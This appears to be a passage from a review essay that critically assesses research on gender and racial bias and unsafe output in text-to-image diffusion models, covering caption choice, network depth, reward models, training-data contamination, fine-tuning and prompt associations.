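### Retraining on new captions

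Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of experiment in *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.1 further on one million images, in four passes. Every run used the same images in the same order, and only the captions differed. One run kept the original LAION captions. Two others used captions written by InternVL2, a vision-language model, with long, detailed captions in one run and a random mix of lengths in the other. The team then generated 100 images for each of 150 occupations.

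Averaged across these occupations, men made up 68% of the people in the training images. The synthetic captions matched the pictures closely, but only 41% of the gendered terms in the original captions were male. Before the extra training, 52% of the people the model drew were men. Afterwards, the share was 62% for the model trained on the original captions and 70% for both models trained on synthetic ones. The runs differed only in their captions, so the captions account for the 8-point gap.

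Training on the original captions made the output more male even though they mention women more often than men, so the models did not simply copy the captions' gender terms. Brack and colleagues suspect that the training images mainly determine the output's gender mix, and that the captions and components such as the text encoder modify it. Their averages can't directly test Seshadri and colleagues' account, because extra men in male-dominated jobs and extra women in female-dominated jobs would cancel out.

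For bakers, electrical engineers and taxi drivers, the models with synthetic captions roughly followed the training images. Psychologists were an exception. Men made up less than 30% of psychologists in both the images and the captions, but about 80% in the output. Brack and colleagues note that psychologists are rare in the million images. With few examples to learn from, the model may have kept an earlier association or extended one from other professions.

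Training only on detailed captions also creates a new mismatch, because the model rarely sees short text like "a photo of a doctor". In the experiment, the model with detailed captions responded to short prompts with bland images that varied little, often on grey backgrounds. Training on captions of random length reduced the problem. This matters for newer systems because developers have widely adopted synthetic captions, including for Stable Diffusion 3. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), which tested recent generators as a source of training data for other models, also found that prompts with only the name of an object class gave a narrow range of images, and that detailed captions widened it. Neither measurement of variety covered gender or race, so the people in such images may or may not become more alike as well.

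### Do deeper networks favor the majority?

A rival explanation attributes the exaggeration to the network. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) start from nearest-neighbour classification, which labels a new item according to the $k$ most similar stored examples. A single odd example can decide the label when $k$ is 1, but when $k$ is large the majority decides, so items from rare classes can be mislabelled as common ones.

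They treat a diffusion model as a similar kind of memory. The training images form valleys in a landscape, and denoising moves a noisy image downhill until it settles in one of them. Two lemmas connect this picture to bias:

1. As the network's representation becomes more abstract, the landscape becomes smoother, and neighbouring valleys merge.
2. An image that settles in a merged valley will most likely show whichever class supplied most of the original valleys.

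Each encoding block of a U-Net makes the representation more abstract, so a deeper network should merge more valleys and generate the majority class more often. Suppose 80% of the valleys belong to one class, and valleys merge at random in groups of three, with each merged valley taking the class of at least two of its members. The probability that a merged valley belongs to the larger class is then $0.8^3+3\times0.8^2\times0.2\approx0.90$. The majority grows from 80% to about 90%, although an even split would stay even. The effect would probably be weaker for real images, because neighbours tend to belong to the same class.

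The first lemma has a mathematical problem. It describes abstraction as a map that pulls points closer together, and it uses the map's inverse to express the old landscape in the new coordinates. But shrinking the distances makes the slopes steeper. If the map halves all distances, so that $z=x/2$, the new landscape is $E(2z)$, and its curvature is four times the original. The valleys can't merge either, because the map would have to discard detail, and an invertible map doesn't. The case for the depth account therefore rests on its experiments.

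Hakemi and colleagues built training sets of handwritten sixes and nines, with sixes making up 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%, and trained models with two to six encoding blocks on each set. The shallowest models roughly matched the proportions in the data, while deeper ones generated fewer nines. The team then used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which 41.68% of the people are men, and generated 10,000 images.

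| Encoding blocks | 2 | 2 (large) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men in generated images | 40.33% | 40.85% | 39.18% | 37.22% | 30.36% | 28.85% |

The six-block model amplified the skew by 12.8 points under Seshadri and colleagues' formula. The model labeled "large" has almost as many parameters but only two blocks, and its skew stayed close to that of the data. The number of parameters therefore doesn't explain the trend.

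The control doesn't rule out a difference in how well the models learned. An ideal network of any depth, sampled accurately, would reproduce the 41.68%, so the deeper networks or their samplers must have fallen short. Longer training or other settings might have closed the gap. In that case, depth would make the data harder to fit, which is a weaker claim than that abstraction favors majorities.

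### From small face models to text-to-image systems

All the models in these two experiments are small and take no prompt, so they learn one mix for the whole dataset instead of one for each description. Hakemi and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 by gradually bypassing its bottleneck. With the bottleneck fully bypassed, the prompts "an actress", "a queen" and "a woman" produced nearly the same picture from the same starting noise. This fits their claim that the bottleneck holds the most abstract information, but they didn't count how often any group appeared.

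The caption experiment puts a rough limit on how large a depth effect could be in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Stable Diffusion's U-Net has four levels, and the CelebA model with four blocks generated 4.5 points fewer men than its data contained. With training captions as prompts, Stable Diffusion amplified the skew by 0.68 points, or 2.05 where the caption gave no gender. The two tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but the caption experiment would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in the six-block CelebA model.

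The depth account makes no clear prediction for newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. These are diffusion transformers, which have no bottleneck, so adding layers doesn't compress the picture the way adding encoding blocks to a U-Net does. Evidence for the account would have to come from text-to-image models that differ only in depth, with the same data, captions and quality of fit.

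### What a comparison of 103 models measures

Many people use a version of Stable Diffusion that someone has trained further, for instance to draw in an anime style. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, compared 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024. They asked each model for 100 random objects, with three images per object, and combined three measures into one score:

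- how unevenly objects that the prompt didn't mention appear across the images;
- how far the objects in a caption of the image differ from those in the prompt;
- how often a classifier fails to recognize the requested object.

Higher scores mean more bias. General-purpose models averaged −1.60 and models for photographic realism −1.59, while art models averaged −1.16 and anime models −1.15. Over the period, the scores of general-purpose models fell and those of art and anime models rose.

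This measure of "bias" penalizes a model for adding things the prompt didn't ask for, such as a tree when someone asks for an apple, so it provides little evidence about gender or racial bias. An anime model that draws a character whatever the prompt gets a poor score even if its characters are evenly split between men and women. The results support only the narrower conclusion that models for a particular style often stray from the prompt.

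The improvement over time is also uneven. Scores improved slightly but steadily from Stable Diffusion 1.4 (−1.64) to 2.1 (−1.69) to 3.5 Large (−1.77), but SDXL, released between the last two, scored −1.45, worse than all three. The comparison is correlational, so it can't show that fine-tuning caused the differences. A better test would measure the same model before and after fine-tuning.

### Training on human preferences

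Some developers add a further stage of training with a reward model, a network that scores how good an image is for a given prompt. Several widely used reward models learned from people who chose between generated images. This stage can shift the mix of people even if the first stage copied it exactly, because its goal is a high score and no longer a match with the data. Developers often add a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving too far from the original model $p_0$. For a reward $r$, prompt $c$ and image $x$, the best possible result is then

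$$p^*(x\mid c)\propto p_0(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,c)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the original model draws men in 60% of its images of doctors, and every image of a man scores exactly $\beta$ higher than every image of a woman. Training multiplies the odds of a man by $e$, from 1.5 to about 4.1, so men now appear in about 80% of the images. With the same gap in scores, a weaker penalty would raise the share further. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of one family of these training methods, calls the extreme case mode collapse, in which the output converges on the few styles and compositions that score best.

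How much this matters for bias depends on whether reward models score people differently by gender or race. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested several of them on sets of images that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person. Two models trained on human preferences, HPS and ImageReward, ranked White people highest on average, even for descriptions such as "dishonest". For occupations, the gap between men's and women's scores tracked US employment figures. However, the models scored men higher in a substantial number of mostly female occupations, but didn't score women higher in mostly male ones.

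The team then measured how optimizing images for these scores changes the people shown. They used ReNO, a method that leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the starting noise over 100 steps to raise the score. First they searched for noise that would produce, for example, a Black female doctor from a prompt that mentions only a doctor. Then they optimized that noise and checked whether the person's appearance had changed. Optimizing for HPS turned 89.2% of the people whom the classifier had labelled non-White into people it labelled White. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. People initially labelled White almost always kept that label.

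The unusual starting noise could explain part of this. The generators rarely draw non-White people unprompted, so the team had to search for noise that produced them, and almost any disturbance might return the image to the default. But when the team reversed the procedure to lower the score, non-White people mostly stayed non-White. The change therefore depends on whether the procedure raises or lowers the score, as expected from the scores.

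Optimizing for the reward model PickScore also made images more sexual in a separate test. The prompts named the person's gender and described ordinary scenes, such as someone eating a pizza or holding a book. The share of images that a classifier flagged as not safe for work rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

These experiments change the noise given to one-step image generators without retraining the generators. They show what the rewards favor, but fine-tuning might have a smaller or larger effect. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after reward training, although its models generate video. The prompts described a "person" doing one of 42 activities, and also specified an ethnicity when the study measured gender. The table converts the paper's scores into percentages.

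| Video model | Men, before → after | White people, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScope → InstructVideo | 74.1% → 76.5% | 91.2% → 92.6% |
| VideoCrafter-2 → T2V-Turbo | 87.9% → 91.5% | 83.3% → 78.1% |

Both models generated more men after the extra training, but the share of White people rose in one and fell in the other. These changes were small compared with the existing skew. InstructVideo trained with HPS alone, while T2V-Turbo also used two other reward models, so its results are weaker evidence about the effect of HPS.

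Cai and colleagues traced the bias further back, to the choices people made. In HPDv2, the dataset behind one version of HPS, annotators comparing a man with a woman preferred the man for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore, they preferred the woman for 11 of 18. Neither count is strong evidence of a general preference. If each activity were equally likely to favor either gender, splits at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 8% of the time for HPDv2 and nearly half the time for Pick-a-Pic. The team's retraining experiments are more informative. When they fine-tuned a video model with different reward models, the gender mix shifted toward the gender each reward model preferred.

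A reward can also push toward balance. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev with a reward for sets of images. The reward adds up the score of the image that best represents each perceived racial group. Adding an image of a missing group therefore raises the reward much more than adding another image of a group already in the set.

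With clear-cut labels, the expected reward for a set of $k$ images is

$$\sum_{d}\left[1-(1-q_d)^k\right]$$

where $q_d$ is the probability that an image shows group $d$. For two groups and two images, a 90–10 mix earns 0.99 + 0.19 = 1.18, and an even mix earns 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.50. With only one image, every mix earns exactly 1, so the reward gives no reason to change.

Onoda and colleagues tested the models on 200 occupations excluded from training. Their fairness score equals 1 when all five racial groups are equally common and 0 when only one appears. Based on a vision-language model's labels, the score for Stable Diffusion 3.5 rose from 0.29 before training to 0.64 after. With training that scored each image separately, it stayed at 0.29. FLUX improved less, by between 0.07 and 0.19 across tests with three classifiers.

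The more balanced version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 also scored slightly higher on PickScore (0.793) than the model did before training (0.784). A generator can therefore score well on at least this preference model without depicting a narrower range of people.

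## What happens when the share of unsafe training images is varied

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich and colleagues varied the share of unsafe images in the training data and trained new models from scratch. Models trained on more unsafe images produce more of them, but a model still produces many even after the researchers removed every unsafe image their filter could find from its training data. The text-to-image studies of gender and race compared training data with output or changed the captions, but none trained new models from scratch after changing how often a group appears in the pictures.

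### Seven training sets for one model

The team started with 7.94 million captioned images, most of them made with the image generator FLUX and the rest with Midjourney. LlavaGuard flagged about 96,000 of these images, or 1.21%, as unsafe. The team lowered this share, called the contamination rate, by removing the flagged images and raised it by repeating them. They also drew smaller sets at random.

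The researchers trained PRX, a diffusion transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, on each set for 100,000 steps of 256 images each, with T5-Gemma as a frozen text encoder. Each trained model then generated one image for each of 10,000 prompts, of which 1,000 were safe and 9,000 were unsafe, with 1,000 for each of LlavaGuard's nine categories of harm. The researchers also used LlavaGuard to judge the generated images.

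| Training images | Contamination rate | Unsafe images in the set | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| about 8 million | 1.21% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| about 8 million | 5% | 412,000, with repeats | 25.5% |
| about 8 million | 9.6% | 829,000, with repeats | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.21% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.21% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

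In the four large sets, unsafe output rises with every increase in contamination, but the first increase matters most. Going from 0% to 1.21% adds 4 percentage points, while going from 5% to 9.6% adds less than one. Friedrich and colleagues summarize all seven results with a curve that levels off:

$$q(p)=16.6+10.6\,\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16}+p^{1.16}}$$

Here $p$ is the contamination rate and $q$ the unsafe output, both in percent. Unsafe output levels off at about 27%, and half of the rise occurs by a contamination rate of 1.2%. The team concludes that uncurated web data already contains enough unsafe images to produce half of the maximum effect. The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, because it used mostly synthetic images. The shape of the curve is also uncertain, because the team fitted four parameters to only four contamination rates.

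The evidence for the rise itself is stronger. Because training involves chance, the team retrained the 0% and 1.21% models with four more random seeds and generated the test images with five seeds for each model. The unsafe rate ranged from 11.4% to 20.1% for the 0% models and from 20.6% to 22.9% for the 1.21% models, so the ranges don't overlap. In the published grid of results, the first row is identical to the first column for both contamination rates, which suggests a copying error. Leaving out that row and column gives averages of 17.9% and 21.7%, and the ranges still don't overlap.

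A model can also score as safer because its images are poor, but filtering doesn't seem to have reduced image quality. The 0% model scored 28.1 on FID, a measure of the distance between generated and real images, and the 1.21% model scored 27.9.

*No Safe Dose* uses LlavaGuard both to determine the share of unsafe training images and to classify the models' output, so the classifier's blind spots affect both measurements. Four of the study's five researchers also helped build LlavaGuard. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) reports that the classifier caught 91% of the unsafe images in a test set, and that people agreed with 88% of its ratings in a separate check. *No Safe Dose* also tested the same output with three other classifiers. All three found more unsafe images from the 1.21% model than from the 0% model, with gaps of 1.8 to 3.6 points, compared with 4 points for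 LlavaGuard.

### Proportion, count or repetition

A larger share of unsafe training images could matter because the model trains on more different unsafe images, because it trains on unsafe images more often, or because of the proportion itself. These explanations have different consequences for a developer. If the number of different unsafe images mattered, a filter that misses one in ten would become less adequate as the collection grew.

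Two of the training sets contain the same 96,000 unsafe images, one among 8 million pictures and the other among 1 million. The model trained on the smaller set produced unsafe images 26.2% of the time, compared with 20.6% for the larger, so the number of different unsafe images can't explain the results on its own. Another set of 1 million pictures has the same proportion of unsafe images as the 8 million set, 1.21%, and therefore an eighth as many of them. The model trained on it produced unsafe images 21.5% of the time, and the difference from 20.6% could be chance.

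The size of the training set does matter when the set is very small. With 100,000 images, the rate rose to 23.5%, too large a change to be chance. A run of 100,000 steps uses 25.6 million images, so the model went through this set 256 times. The pictures it generated also varied less in content.

Neither comparison separates the effect of the proportion of unsafe images from the effect of repeating them. Every run used 25.6 million training images, counting repeats, so a set with eight times the proportion of unsafe images also exposed the model to eight times as many in total. Each unsafe image appeared about 26 times during training on the 1-million-image set with 9.6% unsafe images, compared with about three times for the original collection.

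To separate the effect of the proportion of unsafe images from the effect of the number seen, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model with 0.6% unsafe images for 200,000 steps, by which point it had seen unsafe images about as often as the 1.21% model had after 100,000. Doubling the exposure at the same proportion barely raised the model's unsafe rate on a sample of 4,000 prompts, from 18.4% at 100,000 steps to 18.8% at 200,000. The 1.21% model's rate was 20.0%.

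This is the weakest part of the argument, because the final gap of 1.2 points is only about 1.4 times its standard error and comes from a single run. Longer training also lowers the unsafe rate for other reasons. The rate for the model trained with no unsafe images fell from 33.5% at 25,000 steps to 15.6% at 100,000. A similar decline could have hidden some effect of repetition, though the rates were nearly flat by then. The proportion of unsafe images is still the most likely explanation, since it is what the training loss predicts for an ideal network.

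### Safe prompts and the "17-fold" figure

The contamination rate made a difference only for unsafe prompts. With safe prompts, the share of flagged images was 1.2% at 0% contamination, 0.9% at 1.21%, 1.0% at 5% and 0.5% at 9.6%. With unsafe prompts, it rose from 18.3% to 22.8%, 28.2% and 29.2% across the same four models. The safe-prompt figures are based on 5 to 12 flagged images per model, which the team attributes to classifier error. The test could have missed an increase of a few images in a thousand, but not one as large as the increase with unsafe prompts.

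In the first version of the paper, Friedrich and colleagues describe the step from 1.21% contamination to 20.6% unsafe output as a 17-fold amplification. The arithmetic is correct, but the ratio compares a share of all training images with output for prompts that were 90% unsafe. The same model would have produced about 12% unsafe output on a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, a 10-fold amplification, and would have shown no amplification on safe prompts alone.

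Most of the 20.6% also doesn't come from the flagged images, because 16.6% remains when they are removed from the training data. The flagged images account for the other 4 points, a little over three times their share of the data. Even that isn't bias amplification, because a model that perfectly reproduced the mix of images for each caption would also produce nudity for nearly every request for it.

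The ratio also depends on the classifier. The team used all four classifiers to label the training images and the output of the 1.21% model.

| Classifier | Unsafe training images | Unsafe output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.21% | 20.6% | 17 |
| ShieldGemma | 1.72% | 22.9% | 13 |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 2.43% | 12.0% | 5 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 12.76% | 11.0% | 0.9 |

LlamaGuard-3 rates the model's output as slightly safer than its training data. The classifier may be unsuited to the task, since Helff and colleagues found that it caught fewer than 1% of the unsafe images in their test. But we can learn little about the image model from a figure that ranges from 0.9 to 17.

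### Which kinds of harm respond

Nudity and sexual content followed the contamination rate most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.96 across the seven models (1 would mean that the two always rise together). Hate and self-harm showed no significant correlation with the contamination rate. The last three columns of the table, which cover the large training sets, give the share of all test images that LlavaGuard flagged in each category.

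| Category | Share of unsafe training images, original data | Output at 0% | Output at 1.21% | Output at 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and drugs | 37.5% | 2.92% | 3.72% | 3.68% |
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71% | 4.54% | 5.07% |
| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98% | 5.47% | 7.11% |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39% | 3.20% | 3.88% |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.57% | 0.45% | 1.21% |
| Animal cruelty | 1.6% | 1.00% | 1.35% | 1.99% |
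| Disasters | 0.8% | 1.40% | 1.31% | 2.29% |
| Criminal planning | 0.7% | 0.36% | 0.40% | 0.53% |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23% | 0.18% | 0.60% |

Friedrich and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a model needs direct examples of the unsafe content. To draw a naked body, a model needs training images that show one, so removing those images removes part of the ability. Whether a scene is humiliating depends on who is doing what to whom, and a model may be able to build such a scene from people and objects in harmless training images. The researchers suggest that the text encoder might matter more for categories like humiliation.

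The numbers only partly support this. The rates of hateful and self-harm images rose by only a small number of percentage points because they started close to zero, but both more than doubled as the share of unsafe training images went from 0% to 9.6%. Nudity rose by a factor of 1.9. The increase in images flagged as hateful, from 57 to 121, is also too large to be chance.

The categories also differed in how many distinct images they contained. The original data include only about 200 images of self-harm, too few for their removal to show much. When the team raised the contamination rate, they added equal numbers of images per category, so they had to repeat those 200 images to fill tens of thousands of places. This large increase in self-harm examples produced only a small change in output, which fits the explanation, but a model may learn much less from repeated images than from new ones.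 A fair test would give each category the same number of different images.

Weapons are the other exception. They make up more than a third of the unsafe training images, but removing those images lowered weapons output by only 0.8 points. A likely reason is that LlavaGuard accepts many images of weapons, so a model can still learn what weapons look like. When Helff and colleagues ran it on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled images, it put 36,000 of them in the weapons and drugs category but rated only 11,000 of those unsafe.

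### The 16.6% that filtering leaves

Surprisingly, the model trained without flagged images still produced unsafe images for 16.6% of the prompts. Friedrich and colleagues tested several explanations for this by changing one part of the setup at a time.

| Change to the model with 0% contamination | Unsafe output |
|---|---|
| None | 16.6% |
| Filter with all four classifiers | 13.6% |
| Train on real photographs | 23.1% |
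| Use CLIP as text encoder | 14.7% |
| Use Safe-CLIP as text encoder | 9.6% |
| Increase the model to 3.6 billion parameters | 16.3% |

LlavaGuard could have missed some unsafe images. If it missed 9% of them, as it did in its own test, about 9,000 would have stayed in the training set, or roughly 0.1% of all images. To check their effect, the team kept only images that all four classifiers rated safe. This removed 14.7% of the set, mostly because of LlamaGuard-3, and lowered the unsafe output by only 3 percentage points. With two smaller training sets of equal size, unsafe output was 13.8% with the strict filter and 15.3% with LlavaGuard alone, so the strict filter does help a little. Some unsafe images could still have passed all four classifiers, but there would have to be a great many of them to explain the remaining unsafe output.

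To test whether the synthetic pictures were the problem, the team also trained a model on 1.49 million real web photographs that LlavaGuard had rated safe. The unsafe output rose to 23.1%. The size of the set doesn't explain the increase, because filtered synthetic sets smaller and larger than this one gave 15.3% and 16.6%. Synthetic pictures may contain less of the near-unsafe material that a filter lets through, because the developers of FLUX and Midjourney had already restricted what their models draw, but Friedrich and colleagues didn't test this. The result suggests that the main experiment, which used synthetic pictures, understates how much unsafe output remains when a model is trained on filtered web images.

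Changing the text encoder reduced unsafe output the most. *Safe-CLIP* (2023) introduced a version of CLIP trained further on a synthetic set of safe and unsafe images and captions. Each safe image and caption in that set has an unsafe counterpart, and training moves the vectors of the unsafe pair toward those of the safe one (*SafeR-CLIP*, 2025). An image generator that uses this encoder receives a weakened version of an unsafe request. Unsafe output was 9.6% with this encoder and 14.7% with ordinary CLIP, which is the best comparison because it has the same design. Unsafe output also fell when measured with the other three classifiers.

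Contamination kept its effect with every encoder. Going from 0% to 1.21% added 4.1 points with T5-Gemma, 3.8 with CLIP and 3.4 with Safe-CLIP.

Safe-CLIP's success in reducing unsafe output doesn't show that an ordinary text encoder is at fault. Every prompt reaches the denoising network through the encoder, so an encoder that tones down unsafe requests will lower the unsafe output wherever the problem began. In the May version of the paper, however, the team took the result as evidence that the remaining 16.6% came from unsafe associations the text encoder had learned from its own training data.

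The November version puts the blame on the denoising network instead, partly because of a further test. The researchers averaged T5-Gemma's vectors for 400 unsafe prompts and for 400 safe ones and took the difference, $u$, as an "unsafe" direction. They then removed that direction from each prompt's vectors $c$ during generation:

$$c'=c-\frac{c\cdot u}{u\cdot u}\,u$$

Over 4,096 images, removing the direction changed the unsafe rate from 15.6% to 16.8%, a difference within the margin of error. Removing a random direction gave 15.4%. This shows that unsafe content doesn't depend on that one direction, but it doesn't rule out the text encoder as a cause. The direction is a single average over nine kinds of harm, and removing it leaves most of the difference between "naked" and "clothed" intact.

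The argument that the denoising network is the cause thus relies on ruling out other explanations, and it remains incomplete. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the network combines parts learned from harmless pictures. The larger model's 16.3% shows that tripling the size changes little within one family of models trained on the same data for the same number of steps, but it doesn't settle the question.

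In another test, with 16 images generated from each of 256 prompts, the failures were partly random. No images were unsafe for 57% of the prompts, some were for 40%, and all 16 were for 2%. Blocking a list of known bad prompts would therefore not remove the problem.

LlavaGuard may also have wrongly flagged some of the 16.6%. It flagged about twice as many of the 0% model's images a quarter of the way through training as at the end, and it may mistake malformed bodies for injured or naked ones. Photoroom, which developed PRX, describes a similar recipe in *PRX Part 3* (2026) and attributes the odd anatomy and texture glitches in the resulting images to too little training and too little variety in the data. The models in *No Safe Dose* were trained on a quarter as many images per step, so their images probably have more such flaws. But glitches can't explain all of the flagged images, because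 LlavaGuard flagged only about 1% of the images that the same model generated from safe prompts. Human labels for a sample of the flagged images would show how large the error is.

### Fine-tuning on harmless pictures

After a model's main training, developers often train it further on a small set of attractive pictures before releasing it. One such set is Alchemist, a public collection of 3,350 images, which Startsev and Ustyuzhanin (2025) report improved the image quality of five public models. All four classifiers rated every image in the set as safe, so Friedrich and colleagues used it to test whether the benefit of filtering lasts after this further training.

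After fine-tuning, unsafe output rose in all seven models, by between 4.0 and 9.6 percentage points. The 0% model's rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, which left it less safe than the 1.21% model had been before fine-tuning. Filtering still made a difference, but the gap between the 0% and 9.6% models shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) had already reported a similar effect in models with safety training, in *Safety Alignment Backfires*. They tuned Stable Diffusion models to suppress nudity, then fine-tuned them on pictures of Pokémon. In the worst of three setups, the share of sexual or otherwise unsafe images rose from 3.9% to 20.0%, and in the best it hardly changed. Nudity returned early, before the model had picked up the cartoon style. Kim and colleagues conclude that the new training first undoes the safety training, which had suppressed the model's ability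 to generate nudity without removing it.

The 0% model had no safety training to undo and had never seen the images that LlavaGuard flags, so that explanation can't apply to it. Friedrich and colleagues think that fine-tuning made the model better and its pictures more realistic, so it carried out unsafe requests more convincingly. This explanation is plausible but hasn't been tested.

Fine-tuning may instead have damaged the images, causing the classifier to flag them. The original schedule of 20,000 steps went through the small set about 1,600 times. When the team repeated it with the Safe-CLIP model, the images broke down into artifacts that LlavaGuard flagged. When they cut the schedule to 1,000 steps, the share of flagged images still rose by 8.7 points with T5-Gemma and 9.4 points with Safe-CLIP, so the extreme length of the schedule does not fully explain the rise. Because the rise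 was about the same with both encoders, it probably originates in the denoising network, the only part that fine-tuning changed.

### Why newer models score as less safe

Among the open models that Friedrich and colleagues tested, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2 and Z-Image, newer ones tended to produce more unsafe images. The fine-tuning result offers one explanation. If making a model better at following prompts raises its unsafe rate even when the new training data are harmless, years of improvement in prompt following could also have raised it.

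Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* that two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced unsafe images less often than five multimodal language models, which read text and also generate images. They tested the models on 1,184 unsafe prompts, with ten images per prompt and the external safety systems switched off. On one set of long, descriptive prompts, the Stable Diffusion models had average unsafe rates of 28% and 20%, while the other models ranged from 30% to 61%.

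Much of the Stable Diffusion models' apparent safety came from their failure to produce what the prompts described. For 50 prompts taken from the web forum 4chan, 80% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were damaged, meaning they showed garbled text or meaningless patches. For the multimodal models, at most 4.5% were damaged. OpenAI's moderation tool rated 99.4% of the damaged images as safe. To check whether the unsafe words were causing the damage, Leng and colleagues replaced them with harmless ones, and 75.5% of the images were still damaged. When they translated the long prompts into Chinese, both Stable Diffusion models scored zero because they couldn't follow the prompts.

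These results come from a different classifier and compare two kinds of model rather than older and newer ones. OpenAI's tool rates broken images as safe, whereas LlavaGuard flagged many unfinished images in *No Safe Dose* as unsafe, so the same flaw can lower the unsafe rate in one study and raise it in another. Still, a model that can't draw what a prompt describes can hardly draw it unsafely, and some of the rise in the unsafe rate over the years is probably due to models getting better at drawing what prompts describe.

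Developers' choices about what to filter are another likely cause. Among the released models, nudity stayed roughly level over the years while self-harm increased, which would make sense if developers mainly remove sexual material from their training data. In *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), for example, Black Forest Labs says it filters nudity, pornography and known images of child sexual abuse before training, but doesn't mention filtering violence or self-harm at that stage.

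The same document shows how much safety results depend on the definition of safety. Black Forest Labs hired the firm Cinder to test its FLUX.2 models and several rivals with nearly 4,000 prompts and input images. The tests covered sexual images of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent. In these tests, the FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many failures as other popular open models, and extra training before release had cut their failures by 77% to 98%. A model that does well on such a test can still produce many images that violate LlavaGuard's broader policy.

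Friedrich works for Black Forest Labs, which provided computing resources for *No Safe Dose*. The paper's view that rising unsafe rates need not mean weaker safeguards suits a developer's interests, but Leng and colleagues, who work elsewhere, also point to models' growing abilities. Friedrich's team has released its models, images and labels to researchers, who can check the numbers.

The trend may even understate the harm, since it leaves out a kind that only recent models can produce well. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 current image generators for pictures that are harmful because of what people can do with them, such as forged records or diagrams of dangerous procedures. The generators refused 2.45% of the requests on average. Human reviewers confirmed that many of the resulting images were harmful, but LlavaGuard flagged only 1.6% of the 500 confirmed images it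 was shown.

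## Unsafe images from harmless words and harmless parts

A model can produce an unsafe image even when no word in the prompt asks for one. One reason is association. If a word often accompanied sexual or violent images in training, the model may add such content whenever the word appears. Another is composition, in which the model combines two harmless things into an unsafe scene. Most of the evidence for association comes from early versions of Stable Diffusion, while the main study of composition is from 2026 and includes recent models.

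### Prompts collected from real users

The best-known test set for unrequested harm is I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), introduced in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023). The team built it in September and October 2022 from Lexica, a website that stores Stable Diffusion images with their prompts. They searched for 26 words and phrases, such as "bullying", "theft" and "nudity", and took the prompts behind the top 250 images for each. The searches covered hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Lexica ranks images by how close they are to the search phrase in CLIP's vector space, so a prompt could enter the set because of what its image looked like, regardless of its wording. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts.

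The team generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They counted an image as inappropriate if Q16 flagged it or if NudeNet, a nudity detector, found exposed genitals. By this measure, 39% of images were inappropriate, ranging from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking content. The team estimated Q16's false-positive rate at roughly 9%, so the true figure is probably closer to a third.

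Toxic language in the prompt was a poor predictor of these images. Scores from Perspective, a tool that rates how toxic a text is, correlated only weakly with the share of inappropriate images. Perspective rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, so a filter for offensive language would miss nearly all of them.

Some of the other 98.5% of prompts still describe unsafe images, since a polite request for a nude painting or a battlefield full of corpses isn't toxic in Perspective's sense. I2P mixes such requests with prompts that hint at nothing unsafe, and the 39% average doesn't separate the two. The average is also a poor guide to everyday use, because prompts were included in I2P only if their images had already matched a search for something unpleasant.

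### What the name of a country changes

A smaller experiment in the same study better isolates the effect of a word's associations. Schramowski and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with a country's name or adjective followed by "body", for 50 countries, and generated 100 images for each with the same settings. NudeNet found explicit nudity in 35% of the images on average, and in more than 75% of those for Japan. Only the country changed between prompts, so its name must have caused the differences.

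To see whether the training data could explain these images, the team searched LAION-2B-en for the 100 images closest to each phrase. For Japan, about 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22%. A model that copies the mix of images for each kind of caption would therefore often draw nudity for the Japan phrase, even if the captions never mention it.

The match between data and output is still a correlation. The team also used CLIP for the search, and CLIP's own associations could have raised the share of nude images in the results.

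Stable Diffusion 2.0 offers a rough test, because its developers removed sexual images from the training data. On the country prompts, nudity fell from about 35% to 12%. On I2P's sexual prompts, the share of flagged images fell only from 35% to 29%, and across all of I2P it hardly changed (39% and 40%), as expected from a filter aimed at sexual content. Version 2.0 also had a different text encoder, so the fall in nudity can't be attributed to the filter alone. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025), which tests a way of making image generators safer, still uses the country prompts as harmless wording that reliably leads to nudity, but the result for version 2.0 suggests that this depends heavily on the model.

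### Steering away from a written description of harm

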